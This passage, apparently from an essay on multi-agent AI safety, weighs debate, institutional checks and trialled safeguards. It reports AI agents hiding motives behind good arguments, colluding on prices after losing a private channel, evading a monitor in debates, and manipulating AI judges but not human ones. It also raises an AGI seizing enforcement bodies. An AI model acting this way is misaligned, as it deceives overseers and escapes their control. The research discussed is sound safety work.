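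Singer and Garzino Demo think such teams would also be easier to understand. They argue that an explanation only has to let others assess a claim and build on it, and the transcript of a debate between agents could do that. Critics object that a model's explanations of its own answers may have little to do with how it reached them. Singer and Garzino Demo reply that scientists cannot reliably report their own thought processes either.

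This is a good reply for scientific theories, which others can test whatever their inventor was thinking. It is much weaker when the question is whether to trust an agent. If an agent recommends giving a supplier access to a bank's computers, the agent's real motive matters, and an excellent argument may hide it. This limits what Singer and Garzino Demo's main thesis can contribute to safety, but it is not an objection to the thesis itself, which is about discovery.

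Reading the agents' exchanges also takes a lot of work. The Navier–Stokes swarm sent 2.7 million messages, which one person reading full-time at ten seconds each would need almost four years to get through. Investigators of the July incident relied on an AI model to read the transcripts and worried that it had misled them. Agents that share internal states instead of text would leave nothing a person could read.

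A third argument is that agents need institutions like those of human societies. The usual way to align a model is to have people rate its answers and then train it to produce answers they rate highly. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, compare this to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that it can work for billions of agents. Human societies do not rely on everyone being good. A courtroom works because the judge, the lawyers and the jury have well-defined roles, whoever fills them. Evans and colleagues want similar institutions for agents, with people in some of the roles, so that no concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, regulates itself. For example, a labour department's AI could check whether a company's hiring program discriminates, and an AI that belonged to the courts could check the one used by the executive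 branch.

Both arguments assume that the agents checking one another are independent. Evans and colleagues say that an agent's identity matters less than its ability to fill its role. But if the judge, the lawyers and the jury are copies of one model, they may all overlook the same mistake, even if their roles are clearly defined. To reduce this risk, Singer and Garzino Demo recommend giving agents different instructions and adding some randomness to their output, but they consider differences in training data and design to be the deepest kind of diversity. They argue that a model can't adequately check itself by playing devil's advocate, because it would still have the same gaps in its knowledge.

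Even different models might cooperate when they should not. Hammond and colleagues point out that many safety methods rely on AI systems having different objectives and fail if the systems collude. They found very few studies of how well these methods withstand collusion. Anthropic's sellers still matched one another's prices after losing their private channel, so restricting communication may not prevent collusion as easily as some researchers think.

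Singer and Garzino Demo also expect AI teams to avoid most of the friction that makes diverse human teams difficult, which so far looks too optimistic. According to Anthropic, agents work well together when one can use another like a tool, with clear instructions and a clear result, but they struggle to treat one another as long-lived peers with their own goals. A system of checks and balances requires such peer relationships.

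Finally, institutions need someone to enforce their decisions. A court's ruling matters because officials will carry it out. A market for agents would need a central register and someone with the power to expel members. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI itself, might take over these central parts and use them for their own ends. Dividing that power among several independent bodies would reduce the risk but could slow their response in an emergency.

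I think many agents could be safer than one if they ran on different models, communicated in ways people could inspect, and answered to an authority that none of them controlled. The large swarms of 2026 mostly lacked this diversity of models, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how well a properly diverse group would police itself. It also gives no reason to think that adding agents is enough to make a system safe.

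### Which safeguards people have tried

Several of the proposed safeguards already exist in human markets. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices move too sharply, and online marketplaces depend on reputation systems to let strangers trade. Researchers have tested other safeguards on AI systems, with mixed results. Safer instructions at OpenAI and changes to training at Anthropic greatly reduced bad behaviour in tests. Ju and colleagues retrained honest agents, which protected them from a misleading member, but the AI monitor failed to detect that member in most debates.

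AI judges also have a weakness, because models may be more willing to manipulate them than to manipulate humans. Hammond and colleagues had one model write film reviews for another to score, and the writer tried to manipulate the judge in 4% of cases. It never did so when it believed the judge was human. The writer was a small, old model that the researchers had trained on documents about manipulating AI systems, so the 4% figure doesn't show how often current models would do this. But replacing a market's human judges with AI to save money might still change how the traders behave.

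These trials mostly concern individual agents or small groups. They don't show whether the safeguards would work together in a large market, where agents from competing companies would have much more to gain by cheating. *Distributional AGI Safety* describes such a market but does not test one. Its fee for polluting a shared database, bonds for important jobs, automatic limits on a group's abilities and search for an emerging AGI are all proposals, and Tomašev and colleagues say that many of their measures still need to be developed in practice. Evans and colleagues do not report a trial of their institutions either.

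Tomašev and colleagues recommend first prototyping several market designs for narrow, easily controlled uses. Researchers could, for instance, run the same agents with and without bonds, or with judges from the same company and from a different one, and include some agents that cheat. They could also apply the test for collective agency while the market is still small enough to shut down.
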